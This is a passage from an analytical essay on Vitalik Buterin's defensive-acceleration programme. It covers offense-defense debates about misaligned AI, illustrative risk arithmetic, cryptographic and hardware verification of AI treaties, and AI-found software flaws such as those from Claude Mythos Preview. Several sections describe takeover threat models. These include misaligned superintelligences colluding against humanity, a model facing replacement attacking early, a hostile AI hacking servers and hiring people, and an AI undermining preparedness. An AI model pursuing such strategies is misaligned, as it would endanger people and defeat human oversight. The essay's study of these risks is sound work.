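Kokotajlo shares Buterin's worries about hostility to open-source AI and about making one dominant AI the only plan. He also concedes that longer timelines leave more room for defence, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in his scenario. But they disagree about whether anyone independent of the leading AI will have a trustworthy system that is nearly as capable. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, running to 2035, and predicted that Buterin would get stuck on this point. Buterin did not reply in the thread.

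### Whether there is enough time

The critics who warned Buterin about short timelines expected human-level AI within three years and superintelligence three years after that. Counting from his January 2025 essay, defenders would have until early 2031, and almost two of those six years have passed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that people will use even the time they have. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, he said he hadn't read Buterin's essay. He asked everyone who expects defensive AI to stay ahead where the AI was that could talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even Covid had not led governments to shut down gain-of-function research, in which laboratories make pathogens more dangerous.

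Buterin described the same failure in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, complaining that vaccine programmes had stalled after Covid and that hardly anyone was seriously trying to install the air filtering that everybody supports in theory. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, offers an economic explanation. Safety is often a public good, so the people who supply it get little of the benefit. The makers of the Covid vaccines, for instance, captured almost none of the value they created. Nielsen, a scientist, likes much of d/acc but thinks it leaves open how to make defence pay.

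Progress in AI should speed up defensive work too, but possibly not soon enough. In *The End-State Fallacy*, Lahav, who runs the security company Irregular, accepts that AI may eventually audit every line of code and patch flaws before attackers can use them. But he argues that the next few years will look different because AI is now increasing offensive capability faster than defensive capacity. Even if Buterin's prediction about the endgame is right, it may not help people who need protection through 2028.

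In the AI 2027 exchange, Kokotajlo feared that even a trustworthy AI would lose if it were six months behind. Davidson thought such a gap would matter less, because physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. His argument is plausible for robot armies, which the attacker also has to build, but less reassuring for biology, where the attacker needs a few laboratories and the defender needs equipment in millions of buildings.

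Buterin wants to combine defensive technology with measures that delay superintelligence. He writes in *My response to AI 2027* that superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. He supports legal liability, and one version would hold owners liable for any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. This would give almost everyone with a large computer system a reason to secure it. He also proposes a chip pause, because he thinks a year of emergency effort can achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency. He thinks neither measure would work for long, since whatever requires a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. A pause would help much less if nobody built defences during it.

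This answers the objection in principle, but a funder still has to decide what to pay for first. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2031 could agree with all of it and still spend everything on the delay. Buterin himself also points out a gap in the plan. He considers militaries and those close to them the main source of danger, and they will push for exemptions from any treaty.

### Routes that nobody has closed

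Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, thinks Buterin's method is wrong even if there is enough time. He argued under Kokotajlo's post that showing how to stop a particular bioweapon proves little, because a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any we can think of. Another commenter, Viliam, showed that even a human can improve on the scenario. He suggested that the AI could spend years making preparedness unfashionable, sell filters that catch every virus except its own, keep a list of the people who use other filters, and attack by several methods on the same day.

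Nobody can test a claim about plans that humans can't imagine, and if fully accepted, such a claim would count against every safety measure, including alignment research. It does show that the three routes are only the ones we know about. Buterin has two replies. The first is that superintelligence should help the defender too. He says in *My response to AI 2027* that if a hundred million superintelligent copies can't write secure code, then superintelligence is much weaker than *AI 2027* assumes. This works only if some of those copies are on the defender's side. The second is that defences can deter an attack without guaranteeing a human victory, because an AI that already has a powerful position might not risk it on an attack with a high chance of partly failing. This reply is better because it doesn't require predicting the AI's plan, although the AI could wait until its chances improved.

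A separate objection is that strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* presents this as the "single domain theorem", which says that the whole defence fails if an attacker can win in one domain and winning there is enough for takeover. The premise already contains the conclusion, so the open question is whether winning any single domain would be enough. The post suggests that an incredibly deadly bioweapon plausibly would be. It rates biology as strongly favouring attackers at present and computer security as moderately favouring them, but acknowledges that these ratings are its authors' guesses.

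In *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations*, Schneier describes the same problem for computer networks. The attacker can choose the time and the method, while the defender has to be secure against every type of attack. But he also thinks the balance is more even when governments attack each other, because their operations don't come without warning.

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that an advantage for attackers in one domain need not be fatal, because other domains can compensate. Cannons made castles useless, for example, but he doubts that physical warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. This may be true of wars over territory, where an invader needs to succeed at many things in a row. It doesn't carry over easily to a plague, because good encryption doesn't prevent infection. The three conditions in his later essay support the objection more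 than they support his reply, because a failure in computer security can undo the defence against disease.

Defence in one place can create danger in another. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* illustrates this with three imaginary countries, one of which, Countryland, builds impenetrable walls to keep out a neighbour. A second neighbour has infectious biological weapons, which it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls now protect that neighbour from its own weapons. The essay measures each balance as the attacker's cost divided by the defender's, so a higher number means more safety. The walls raise the balance with the first neighbour from 1:2 to 3:1. But if the balance with the second falls to 1:50, the geometric mean of the two is about 1:4, and the region is more dangerous than before. The essay still supports some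 defensive technology, especially in biology, but its author thinks supporters of d/acc pay too little attention to alliances and political institutions.

### What one defence is worth

A simple product helps to show how much these objections matter:

benefit of a defence = (share of risk through that route) × (share of attacks blocked) × (chance it is ready in time)

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of catastrophic AI risk comes through hacking, that a new security technology would block 20% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and that it has a 25% chance of being ready in time. The technology would then remove 30% × 20% × 25% = 1.5% of the total risk. Buterin told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at 8 or 9%. If the total risk is 9%, the technology would lower it to about 8.87%.

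Even that would be a bargain at $10 million by these funders' standards. The formula also shows how much a delay could help. If a delay raised the chance of being ready from 25% to 75%, the same technology would remove 4.5% of the risk.

The calculation so far assumes that a blocked attacker gives up. If the attacker can try other routes, the defence prevents a catastrophe only when those fail too, so the benefit must be multiplied by the chance that they fail. If the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding another way, the benefit falls from 1.5% to 0.75%. At 80% it falls to 0.3%, and at 95% to 0.075%. A comment on *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* makes the general point that a change in one dimension may shift the overall balance by a smaller amount, or by a larger one near a tipping point.

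There is a tipping point here as well, because several defences together can be worth far more than the sum of their separate benefits. If an attacker tries all three of Buterin's routes, each with an independent 10% chance of success, at least one attempt succeeds 27% of the time. Halving the chance on one route lowers this to 23%, and halving it on all three lowers it to 14%, so three defences are worth about three times as much as one.

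If the attacker now has a 90% chance on each route, the overall chance of success is 99.9%. Halving the chance on one route lowers the overall chance only to about 99.5%. Halving it on all three lowers the overall chance to 83%, a reduction about 37 times as large. If it is halved on two routes but stays at 90% on the third, the overall chance is still 97%.

Against a strong attacker, then, the d/acc programme makes little sense unless its defences are developed together. The value of funding only cryptography depends on other people protecting the air and the information supply. For the same reason, showing that each technology does little on its own is not enough to reject the whole programme.

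Both calculations assume that a failed attack has no consequences for the attacker. If a failure alerts people who can shut the attacker down, there may be no second attempt, and each defence regains much of its original value.

### Which attackers it would stop

How easily an attacker can switch routes depends mainly on the kind of attacker. The percentages below are again illustrative. They keep the earlier 30%, 20% and 25% and change only the chance that a blocked attacker succeeds another way.

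| Threat | Chance of succeeding another way | Share of that threat's risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Small human groups misusing AI | 20% | 1.2% |
| Many moderately capable misaligned systems | 60% | 0.6% |
| One far superior system | 95% | 0.075% |

The case for defensive technology is strongest against human misuse. A terrorist group has few people and little money, and if its virus fails, it can't easily turn to hacking power stations. The defenders will usually have AI at least as good as the group's. The need for hands-on skill may be an obstacle too. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic on the future of biosecurity* describes a trial in which people attempted a series of laboratory tasks in viral genetics. Among those with AI models, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the AI group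 did slightly better on four of the five tasks. The trial could also have missed a moderate effect because so few people finished, and newer models may help more.

Attackers still have advantages. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* reports a RAND team's finding that biology currently favours offence, and that defenders' one remaining advantage, better access to resources, may not last. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that are trivial to make and could threaten civilization. If any exist, he thinks the only sensible protection is not to discover them, and d/acc has no method for preventing their discovery. Defensive technology is also poorly suited to stopping national militaries, which can afford to try several routes at once.

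The case for defensive technology is mixed when there are many moderately capable misaligned systems. Such systems might attack early, before they are sure of winning. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's explanation that a model due for replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance. Ordinary defences could well stop such a rushed attack, and each failed attack would warn people about the next.

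According to the same post, a defensive AI that obeys its owners is at a disadvantage because it also has to obey the law, while a hostile one can break into servers, steal money and hire people with it. The defender gets some advantages from obeying the law, including cooperation from the authorities and public credibility. But if a hostile AI could take over without breaking any law, nobody would have the right to stop it.

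Much also depends on whether the systems would cooperate with one another. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences would probably join forces against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson replied that any one of them could expose the others in return for a reward, and that humans have courts and contracts to make their promises credible. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thought no such deal could hold with a superintelligence because people could not enforce it. His objection is much weaker for systems near human level, which people might still be able to check and punish. Demski noted that even if hundreds of companies built AI, they would use similar methods and data, so their systems might all go wrong in the same way, whatever their level of capability.

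The argument for defensive technology is weakest against a single, far superior AI system. Such a system can switch routes of attack almost at will, may have designed the defences itself, and may have persuaded the people in charge that they don't need any. Kokotajlo points out that protecting France's power grid from hackers wouldn't be enough if France also had to beat robot armies from the world's two largest economies.

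Buterin's best answer is that such a system need not exist. In *My response to AI 2027*, he describes the leading AI's power over everyone else as "a knob" that people can still adjust. He told 80,000 Hours that whether they can depends partly on how AI improves. If every system's capability doubles each year, one that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead, but if growth is faster than exponential, the lead grows. For instance, if capability squared at each step, a 10% lead would become a 21-fold lead after five steps. Nielsen is very sceptical that several rival systems would stay level, because information industries often end up with one dominant firm.

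If he is right, defensive technology would have to help before anyone builds such a system. Buterin sees one way it could, because much of the secure hardware that defence requires would also help countries check that others were complying with a treaty on the most advanced chips.

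## Can cryptography verify what AI developers do?

A treaty on advanced chips would work only if each side could check on the others, and cryptography can now do part of the checking. Two systems that came out in November 2026 can prove which AI model produced a given text, though this takes roughly 40 to 95 times the computing resources needed to produce it. But no proof can reveal a computer that its owner keeps secret, and most of the unsolved problems in enforcing an AI agreement concern hardware and inspection.

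*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Where a developer has declared what its chips are doing, inspectors need to confirm that the models and outputs were produced as declared, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. They also need to confirm that known data centres aren't doing undeclared work, and that there are no hidden ones. Proofs help most with showing how a model or an output was produced.

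### Proving which model answered

Someone who sends a question to a hosted AI model gets back only text. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that a routing service could secretly substitute another model to save money. A government inspector would have a similar problem checking that a company was still running the model that testers had approved.

A toy model shows how a proof could settle this. It has two weights (numbers learned in training), 2 and 3. It multiplies its two inputs by the weights, adds the results, divides by 4 and rounds down. With the inputs 5 and 4, the sum is 2 × 5 + 3 × 4 = 22, so the output is 5. The developer proves this in four steps.

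1. Commit. The developer puts the weights through a hash function in pairs, then does the same with the results, until only one short number remains. It publishes this number, called a Merkle root. Any change to a weight would change the root, so the developer can't swap models later.
2. Turn the computation into equations. The sum s must equal 2 × 5 + 3 × 4. The output q must satisfy s = 4q + r, where the remainder r is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The only solution is s = 22, q = 5 and r = 2. Some steps in a real model, such as exponentials, have no simple equation. For these, the developer shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.
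3. Prove. The developer could just reveal all the numbers, but then the checker would have to redo the whole computation. A method called sumcheck avoids this. The weights 2 and 3 lie on the line 2 + t, at t = 0 and t = 1. The inputs 5 and 4 lie on the line 5 − t. The developer multiplies the two expressions and sends the result, 10 + 3t − t².
4. Verify. The checker puts in t = 0 and t = 1, gets 10 and 12, and confirms that they add up to 22. She then picks a random value, say t = 7, where the formula gives −18. The developer must now reveal the value of the weights' line at 7, which is 9, and prove that it fits the published root. The checker knows the inputs, so she works out their line herself and gets −2. Since 9 × −2 = −18, she accepts.

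If the developer had claimed a sum of 23, it would have needed a different quadratic formula, and two different quadratics agree at at most two values of t. The checker picks t from billions of possibilities or more, so a false formula almost never passes. The checker saves no work when there are only two weights, but each round halves the list of numbers still to check, so a list of about a million needs only 20 rounds. As in Alice's proof, a hash can replace the checker's random choices, which lets the developer publish one proof for everybody.

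All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, so a false output can satisfy the equations. With Alice's modulus of 23, the false output q = 11 would also pass, with r = 1, because 4 × 11 + 1 = 45, which leaves a remainder of 22 when divided by 23. The equations therefore have to limit the size of every number. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) does this for full-sized language models, with a prime of about 2.1 billion and a limit calculated for each operation.

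The toy proof also leaks information about the weights through the value 9. A zero-knowledge version would mask such values with random numbers. Sable doesn't include this masking, and Solberg warns that about 20,000 proofs would expose the weights of a closed model. For now, Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

A further complication is that real models use floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer. Solberg first converts the model to whole numbers, and the developer then has to serve this converted version to its customers. The conversion reduces accuracy somewhat. On a standard collection of text, the converted model's first choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original's 86.3% of the time. Two newer models lost less than two percentage points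 on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

### What a proof costs

As recently as 2025, *DiFR* described zero-knowledge proofs as impractical for language models. It cited one system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Another, zkLLM, took 803 seconds for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At one pass per token, proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take more than 18 days.

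Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove that 4,096 tokens came from a 32-billion-parameter model. Generating the proof costs 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Checking it takes 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor and doesn't require the model's weights.

Most of the difference from 18 days comes from counting one proof for the whole text instead of one for each token. A model writes one token at a time, but it can process a finished text in a single pass, and one proof can cover that pass. By Solberg's measure, Sable is also 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, but this accounts for only a small part of the gap.

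Anthropic's FlashProve handles a much larger model, a version of Llama 4 that uses about 16 billion of its 400.7 billion parameters for each token. Unlike Sable, FlashProve hides the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. According to Solberg, FlashProve processes 1,024-token stretches at about 111 tokens a second, and by default each proof confirms only the next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply to a looser standard.

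Results on ordinary processors are more modest. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and 526 seconds for a larger one, with only 16 tokens of text. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 57.1 tokens a minute for a model with 0.27 billion parameters. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so that many machines can share the work.

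Proofs of training are further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves one 512-token challenge in 15.7 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion parameters and in 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. A trillion training tokens, which is little by current standards, would contain about two billion stretches of that length. Proving them all for the larger model would take one prover about 8,000 years. These times cover only the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and not the further computation needed to adjust its weights.

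| Source | Parameters | What the system proves | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | 0.8 billion | 16 tokens of context, on a CPU | 526 s |
| *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* | 0.27 billion | 57 tokens, on a CPU | 60 s |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | one 512-token training challenge | 130.6 s |
| Solberg, on Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |
| Solberg, on Sable | 32 billion | 16,384 tokens | 398 s |
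| Solberg, on FlashProve | 400.7 billion | one token after 1,024 others | about 9 s |

In June 2026, before Sable and FlashProve appeared, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) called such systems early-stage infrastructure. That still seems right for the largest commercial models, but the computation needed to prove inference (running a finished model) is no longer prohibitive.

### Checking a random sample

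Another method, which takes less computation, is to re-run some of the developer's steps and compare the results. If 1% of the steps are false, a checker who tests 300 at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one. At that same 1% rate, 300 checks work about as well for a billion steps as for a million.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of steps that are false. If one step in 10,000 is false, finding a false step with 95% probability takes about 30,000 checks. If one in a million is false, 300 checks will find a false step 0.03% of the time. Sampling therefore suits rules that a developer can break only on a large scale. If a company had secretly replaced a tenth of a declared training run with other work, 29 checks would catch it with 95% probability. Sampling would do little to enforce a ban that a single answer can violate, such as a ban on helping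 someone make a biological weapon.

The developer also has to commit to every step before it learns which ones the checker will test. If the sample is derived from a hash of the developer's own commitment, the developer can make trivial changes to the committed data until the sample misses the false steps. Cryptographers call this grinding, and *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) includes an experiment on it. One remedy is to choose the sample using a public source of random numbers that the developer can't predict.

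Re-running a computation to check it requires loading the secret weights onto a computer that both sides trust. The checker must also allow for innocent rounding differences between machines, a problem *DiFR* tries to solve. Proofs avoid both difficulties, so it makes sense to combine them with sampling. *Seal, Then Sample* commits to a whole computation and then proves only some of the model's layers. It reached a model with 70 billion parameters, but only in a single run.

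*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) goes further by checking only the artificial neurons along a random path through the model. Committing to the computation took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on the same 7-billion-parameter model. But a small change elsewhere in the model could go undetected.

Sampling also makes full proofs affordable. At Solberg's price, 300 proofs of 4,096 tokens each would cost about $19. A company that proved one reply in a thousand, at 50 times the cost of generating it, would add 5% to its computing bill. Even for training, 300 of the challenges in *zkLLMPoT* would take about 11 hours at the largest size it tested.

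### Secret models and secret questions

These proofs protect the developer's secrets but not the examiner's. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that two proposals for zero-knowledge audits let the model's owner see the whole audit. A company that has seen the questions might train on them, perhaps by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models.

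Secure enclaves can protect both sides. Trask and colleagues describe how an enclave earns a user's trust:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can recognize the signature of a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops.
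3. As the software loads, each layer computes a hash of the next one before handing over control. The chip signs the hashes together with a random number that the user has just sent, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. This is the attestation.
4. The user, or somebody she trusts, rebuilds the software from public source code and compares the hashes. She sends her data only if they all match.

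In an evaluation, the developer uploads a model and the examiner uploads questions. Both approve the code, and the enclave releases only the results they agreed on. The code may contain trade secrets, so either side can hide parts of it. Software then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

OpenMined, the nonprofit that got most of the grants for this kind of work, first tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a trial run with substitutes for the real secrets. GPT-2 replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers needed 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest writing, reviewing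 and approving the code.

The second pilot, in August 2026, used real secrets. AVERI, a nonprofit that checks AI systems, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own test with private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean setting. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that Google couldn't see the questions and the examiners couldn't see the model's weights. The nonprofit OpenMined credits Coefficient Giving's support with taking the work from early prototypes to this test, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

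Trask and colleagues expect the enclave to slow computation by less than 5%. They found that the main obstacle was still human work, chiefly legal agreements and code review. They also acknowledge three gaps in the protection. First, running Gemini entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so the examiners could not inspect or restrict all the code, a limitation AVERI accepted. Second, outsiders can't exactly reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation reports.

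The last gap is the most serious because the cloud provider was also the company under examination, and an enclave is meant to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer conspire. The arrangement may be good enough for a voluntary test where the main worry is an accidental leak, but it would be a weak basis for catching a company that wanted to cheat.

The pilot also used only one graphics processor and a small model. The largest models need many processors, and the report on the 2024 rehearsal warns that the timing of messages between them could leak information. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) suggests that governments could use enclaves to test models on secret national-security data,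 and that auditors could build businesses around private test questions.

Attackers with physical access to the hardware have broken enclaves. This is a limited worry in ordinary cloud computing, because the provider guards the building and wants to keep its customers. But under a treaty, the party that inspectors suspect may own the building and spend months alone with the machines.

### Taps, meters and chips that keep records

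Inspectors verifying compliance with an AI agreement would need to monitor thousands of chips for months. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to do this, any one of which could eventually be enough on its own.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are built into AI chips, are the most direct way to verify what developers do. A chip could start only if its basic software carried a valid signature, then keep a record of its work for confidential analysis. Some versions of these features are already common because they improve security. Hardware-enabled mechanisms could give inspectors the fullest view of what the chips are doing, but some technical problems remain unsolved, and owners might have to replace insecure chips.

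Network taps are separate devices on the connections between chips. Both sides would vet the taps, which would copy the traffic and compare it with the work the owner had declared. Baker and colleagues include in this category the flexible hardware-enabled guarantees that Jaan Tallinn and others have funded. Some taps could be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions would need new hardware next to the chip.

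Analog sensors record physical quantities such as power use. Suppose inspectors estimate from a data centre's meters that it did 100 units of computing in a month, and a trusted computer confirms 88 units of declared work by re-running samples. The inspectors would then have 12 units to ask about. Sensors are easier to install than a new chip, but an owner could try to disguise one kind of work as another, or declare wasteful work to fill the gap. Baker and colleagues list detecting such disguises as an open problem.

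They also describe three methods that rely on people: protection and rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. These need little new technology and could start soon. How well they would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### A pause that runs on signatures

In January 2025, Buterin proposed a hardware pause that would enforce a rule directly. A small trusted chip would let industrial AI hardware run only in weeks when three international bodies, at least one without military ties, had all signed.

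Buterin argues that the quality of AI depends heavily on computing power, so cutting that power by 90 to 99% for one to two years could decide whether people win a fast struggle against a runaway system. He prefers this approach to rules based on the cost of training, which go out of date as methods change. Developers would lose almost nothing until the bodies withheld a signature.

The same signatures would work on every device. As an optional safeguard, Buterin suggests that each device also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, which would make it harder to pass them privately to a favoured army. He also thinks the inconvenience of connecting every week would help, because it would make people resist any attempt to extend the scheme to laptops.

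Because all three signatures are required, any one body can start a pause by withholding its own, and anyone who wanted to keep the chips running would have to steal or forge every missing signature. But the requirement also makes accidental shutdowns likely. If each body independently had a 1% chance of failing to sign in any given week, the chance of at least one unplanned shutdown within a year would be 79%. A grace period would make accidents less likely, but it would also delay a deliberate pause.

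The scheme also can't cover chips without the mechanism, including all those already in use. If the world's computing power doubled every year, nobody retired old chips, and every new chip carried the mechanism, it would take more than three years to cover 90% of computing power and almost seven to cover 99%. People who expect superintelligence by 2031 would have to start almost immediately.

Little of this needs new cryptography, since engineers have used digital signatures for decades. The hard parts are building a chip that actually stops working without them and convincing rival governments that it will.

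### Looking inside the chip

Governments are unlikely to rely on a rival's chip just because the rival's engineers vouch for it. In November 2026 Buterin argued for chips that each side could physically inspect for itself.

Some inspection is already possible. Silicon lets infrared light through, so a suitable camera can photograph the circuits inside a finished chip. *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* applies this technique to detecting hidden memory, which an attacker could use to prepare malicious operations outside the areas that security checks cover. Even the smallest memory blocks are large enough to see clearly in the image, so the chip's owner can count them with basic home equipment and compare the number with the published design. A match rules out this important kind of tampering, but it doesn't confirm that every tiny connection is correct.

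The comparison requires a published design. According to *Trust Everything*, manufacturing processes with openly available design kits go down to about 130 nanometres, where closed hardware was some 20 years ago, and the resulting chips are mainly for teaching. A faster-growing group of projects publishes the chip's logic but not its physical layout. A 20-year-old process can't produce a competitive AI chip, but it should be good enough for the small chip in Buterin's pause, which only has to check a few signatures.

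A trustworthy small chip doesn't help if the owner can bypass it, so inspectors would still need to examine the larger chip and the connection between the two. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) reviews ways to protect chips from tampering between design and production. It finds that no single technique is sufficient and recommends several layers of protection. Baker and colleagues treat matching a scanned chip to its written design as an unsolved problem.

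### How much of the work is cryptography?

Very little of the research that Baker and colleagues call for is new cryptography. They list eleven open problems for their three technical methods, including the design of network taps, tamper-proof enclosures, vetted open-source designs for secure chips, and better predictions of how much power a given workload should use. Several rely on existing cryptography, such as signatures and encrypted memory, but none involves developing a new kind of proof.

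That list dates from July 2025, a few months before *DiFR* called such proofs impractical. The proofs deserve a larger place on it now that their overhead can be as low as about 50 times. A regulator could test a model, record its Merkle root, and later demand proofs for a random sample of replies, without holding the weights or building a trusted computer to re-run the model. Within a few years, proofs could become a practical way to check declared inference, and perhaps later samples of training.

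Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that many ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible but that measures such as inspecting data centres could often replace them. If so, the advantage of cryptography is mostly political, because a government that would never let foreign inspectors handle its best models might accept a proof that reveals nothing about them. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose secrets and concentrate power. Like Buterin, they want several parties to approve any enforcement action.

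Better proofs and better chips can't establish whether a rule is a good one. A proof can show that the model in use is the one that passed a test, but not that the test would have found a dangerous ability or that the model will behave well elsewhere. Baker and colleagues accept that even perfect verification of a technical rule would leave open whether the rule made anyone safer.

Finding undeclared computers is a job for inspectors and intelligence agencies. A developer could prove every step of a declared project while running a second one in another building, and no number of random checks on the first would reveal the second. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) therefore examines ways to track chips, along with on-site inspections and export controls. It considers only specialized AI chips and leaves open whether people could use consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors to break an agreement.

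One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would combine tamper-proof cameras, on-chip mechanisms and on-site inspectors. It compares the inspectors to those in American slaughterhouses, which may not operate without an inspector present. If these methods can't give enough assurance about what certain chips are doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Inspectors would then keep checking that the chips were off, which is far easier than finding out what they are computing.

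## Would more secure open-source software prevent a catastrophe?

The cameras, chips and proof systems that treaty inspectors would rely on all run software, and most modern software contains open-source components. Better security in those components would make many attacks harder, including attempts to steal an AI model. It is less clear that this would prevent a catastrophe, because cyberattacks have rarely killed many people and a determined attacker usually has other ways in. More money would help most with repairs, since AI now finds serious flaws much faster than volunteers can fix them.

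### One flaw in many systems

In 2014 researchers found a flaw, called Heartbleed, in the free encryption library OpenSSL. A computer could check that a server was still connected by sending a short message and asking for it back. The request also gave the message's length, but OpenSSL didn't check that the length was correct. An attacker could send one letter, claim the message was 64,000 letters long, and receive the letter followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory. Sometimes that included passwords or the site's private key.

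The Heartbleed bug, a single missing comparison in the OpenSSL library, exposed about half a million websites, and attackers could use the same request against all of them. OpenSSL's maintainers had been receiving roughly $2,000 a year in donations. But one person's fix to shared code also protects everyone who installs it.

*The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a similar case from October 2026. Several groups using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites. The flaw lets an attacker take over the server of any site running an unpatched version. The maintainers wanted to distribute the fix before announcing the problem, but Dan Lorenc, a cofounder of the security company Chainguard, decided to release corrected builds early, and the secret came out more than six hours ahead of schedule.

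Lorenc also said that his team found the flaw themselves the same night that one of its original discoverers told them something was coming in PHP. A hostile team with the same hint and similar tools could presumably have found it too.

### What Mythos changed

An attacker has to find a flaw, such as OpenSSL's missing length check, and then exploit it, which in that case meant writing requests that reliably extracted something valuable. AI models had been improving at both for at least a year when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability.

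Anthropic instead gave the model to Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix it first. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists several old flaws that the model had found. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. Another flaw was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

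For many flaws that still had no fix, Anthropic published only a hash of the details. The hash lets the company show later what it knew in April without helping attackers now. Developers can commit to a model's weights in the same way in a cryptographic proof. Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic added about 150 more organizations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

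Outside testers agreed that the model was unusually capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. But Quinn, who covered the tests for the news site Digit, stressed that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because the simulated networks were vulnerable.

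The most careful public review is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they were looking at results from an earlier version of Mythos and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests.

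The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI knew of no public test still hard enough to measure how well models do this, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 major organizations had reported. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, so part of the increase may come from more searching rather than a better model. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model, but this comparison also doesn't show how much effort went into each search.

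The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners before Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were good at finding flaws. It also suggests that a well-maintained program can start to run out of flaws that current tools can find, which is what defenders hope for. But curl is far smaller than an operating system.

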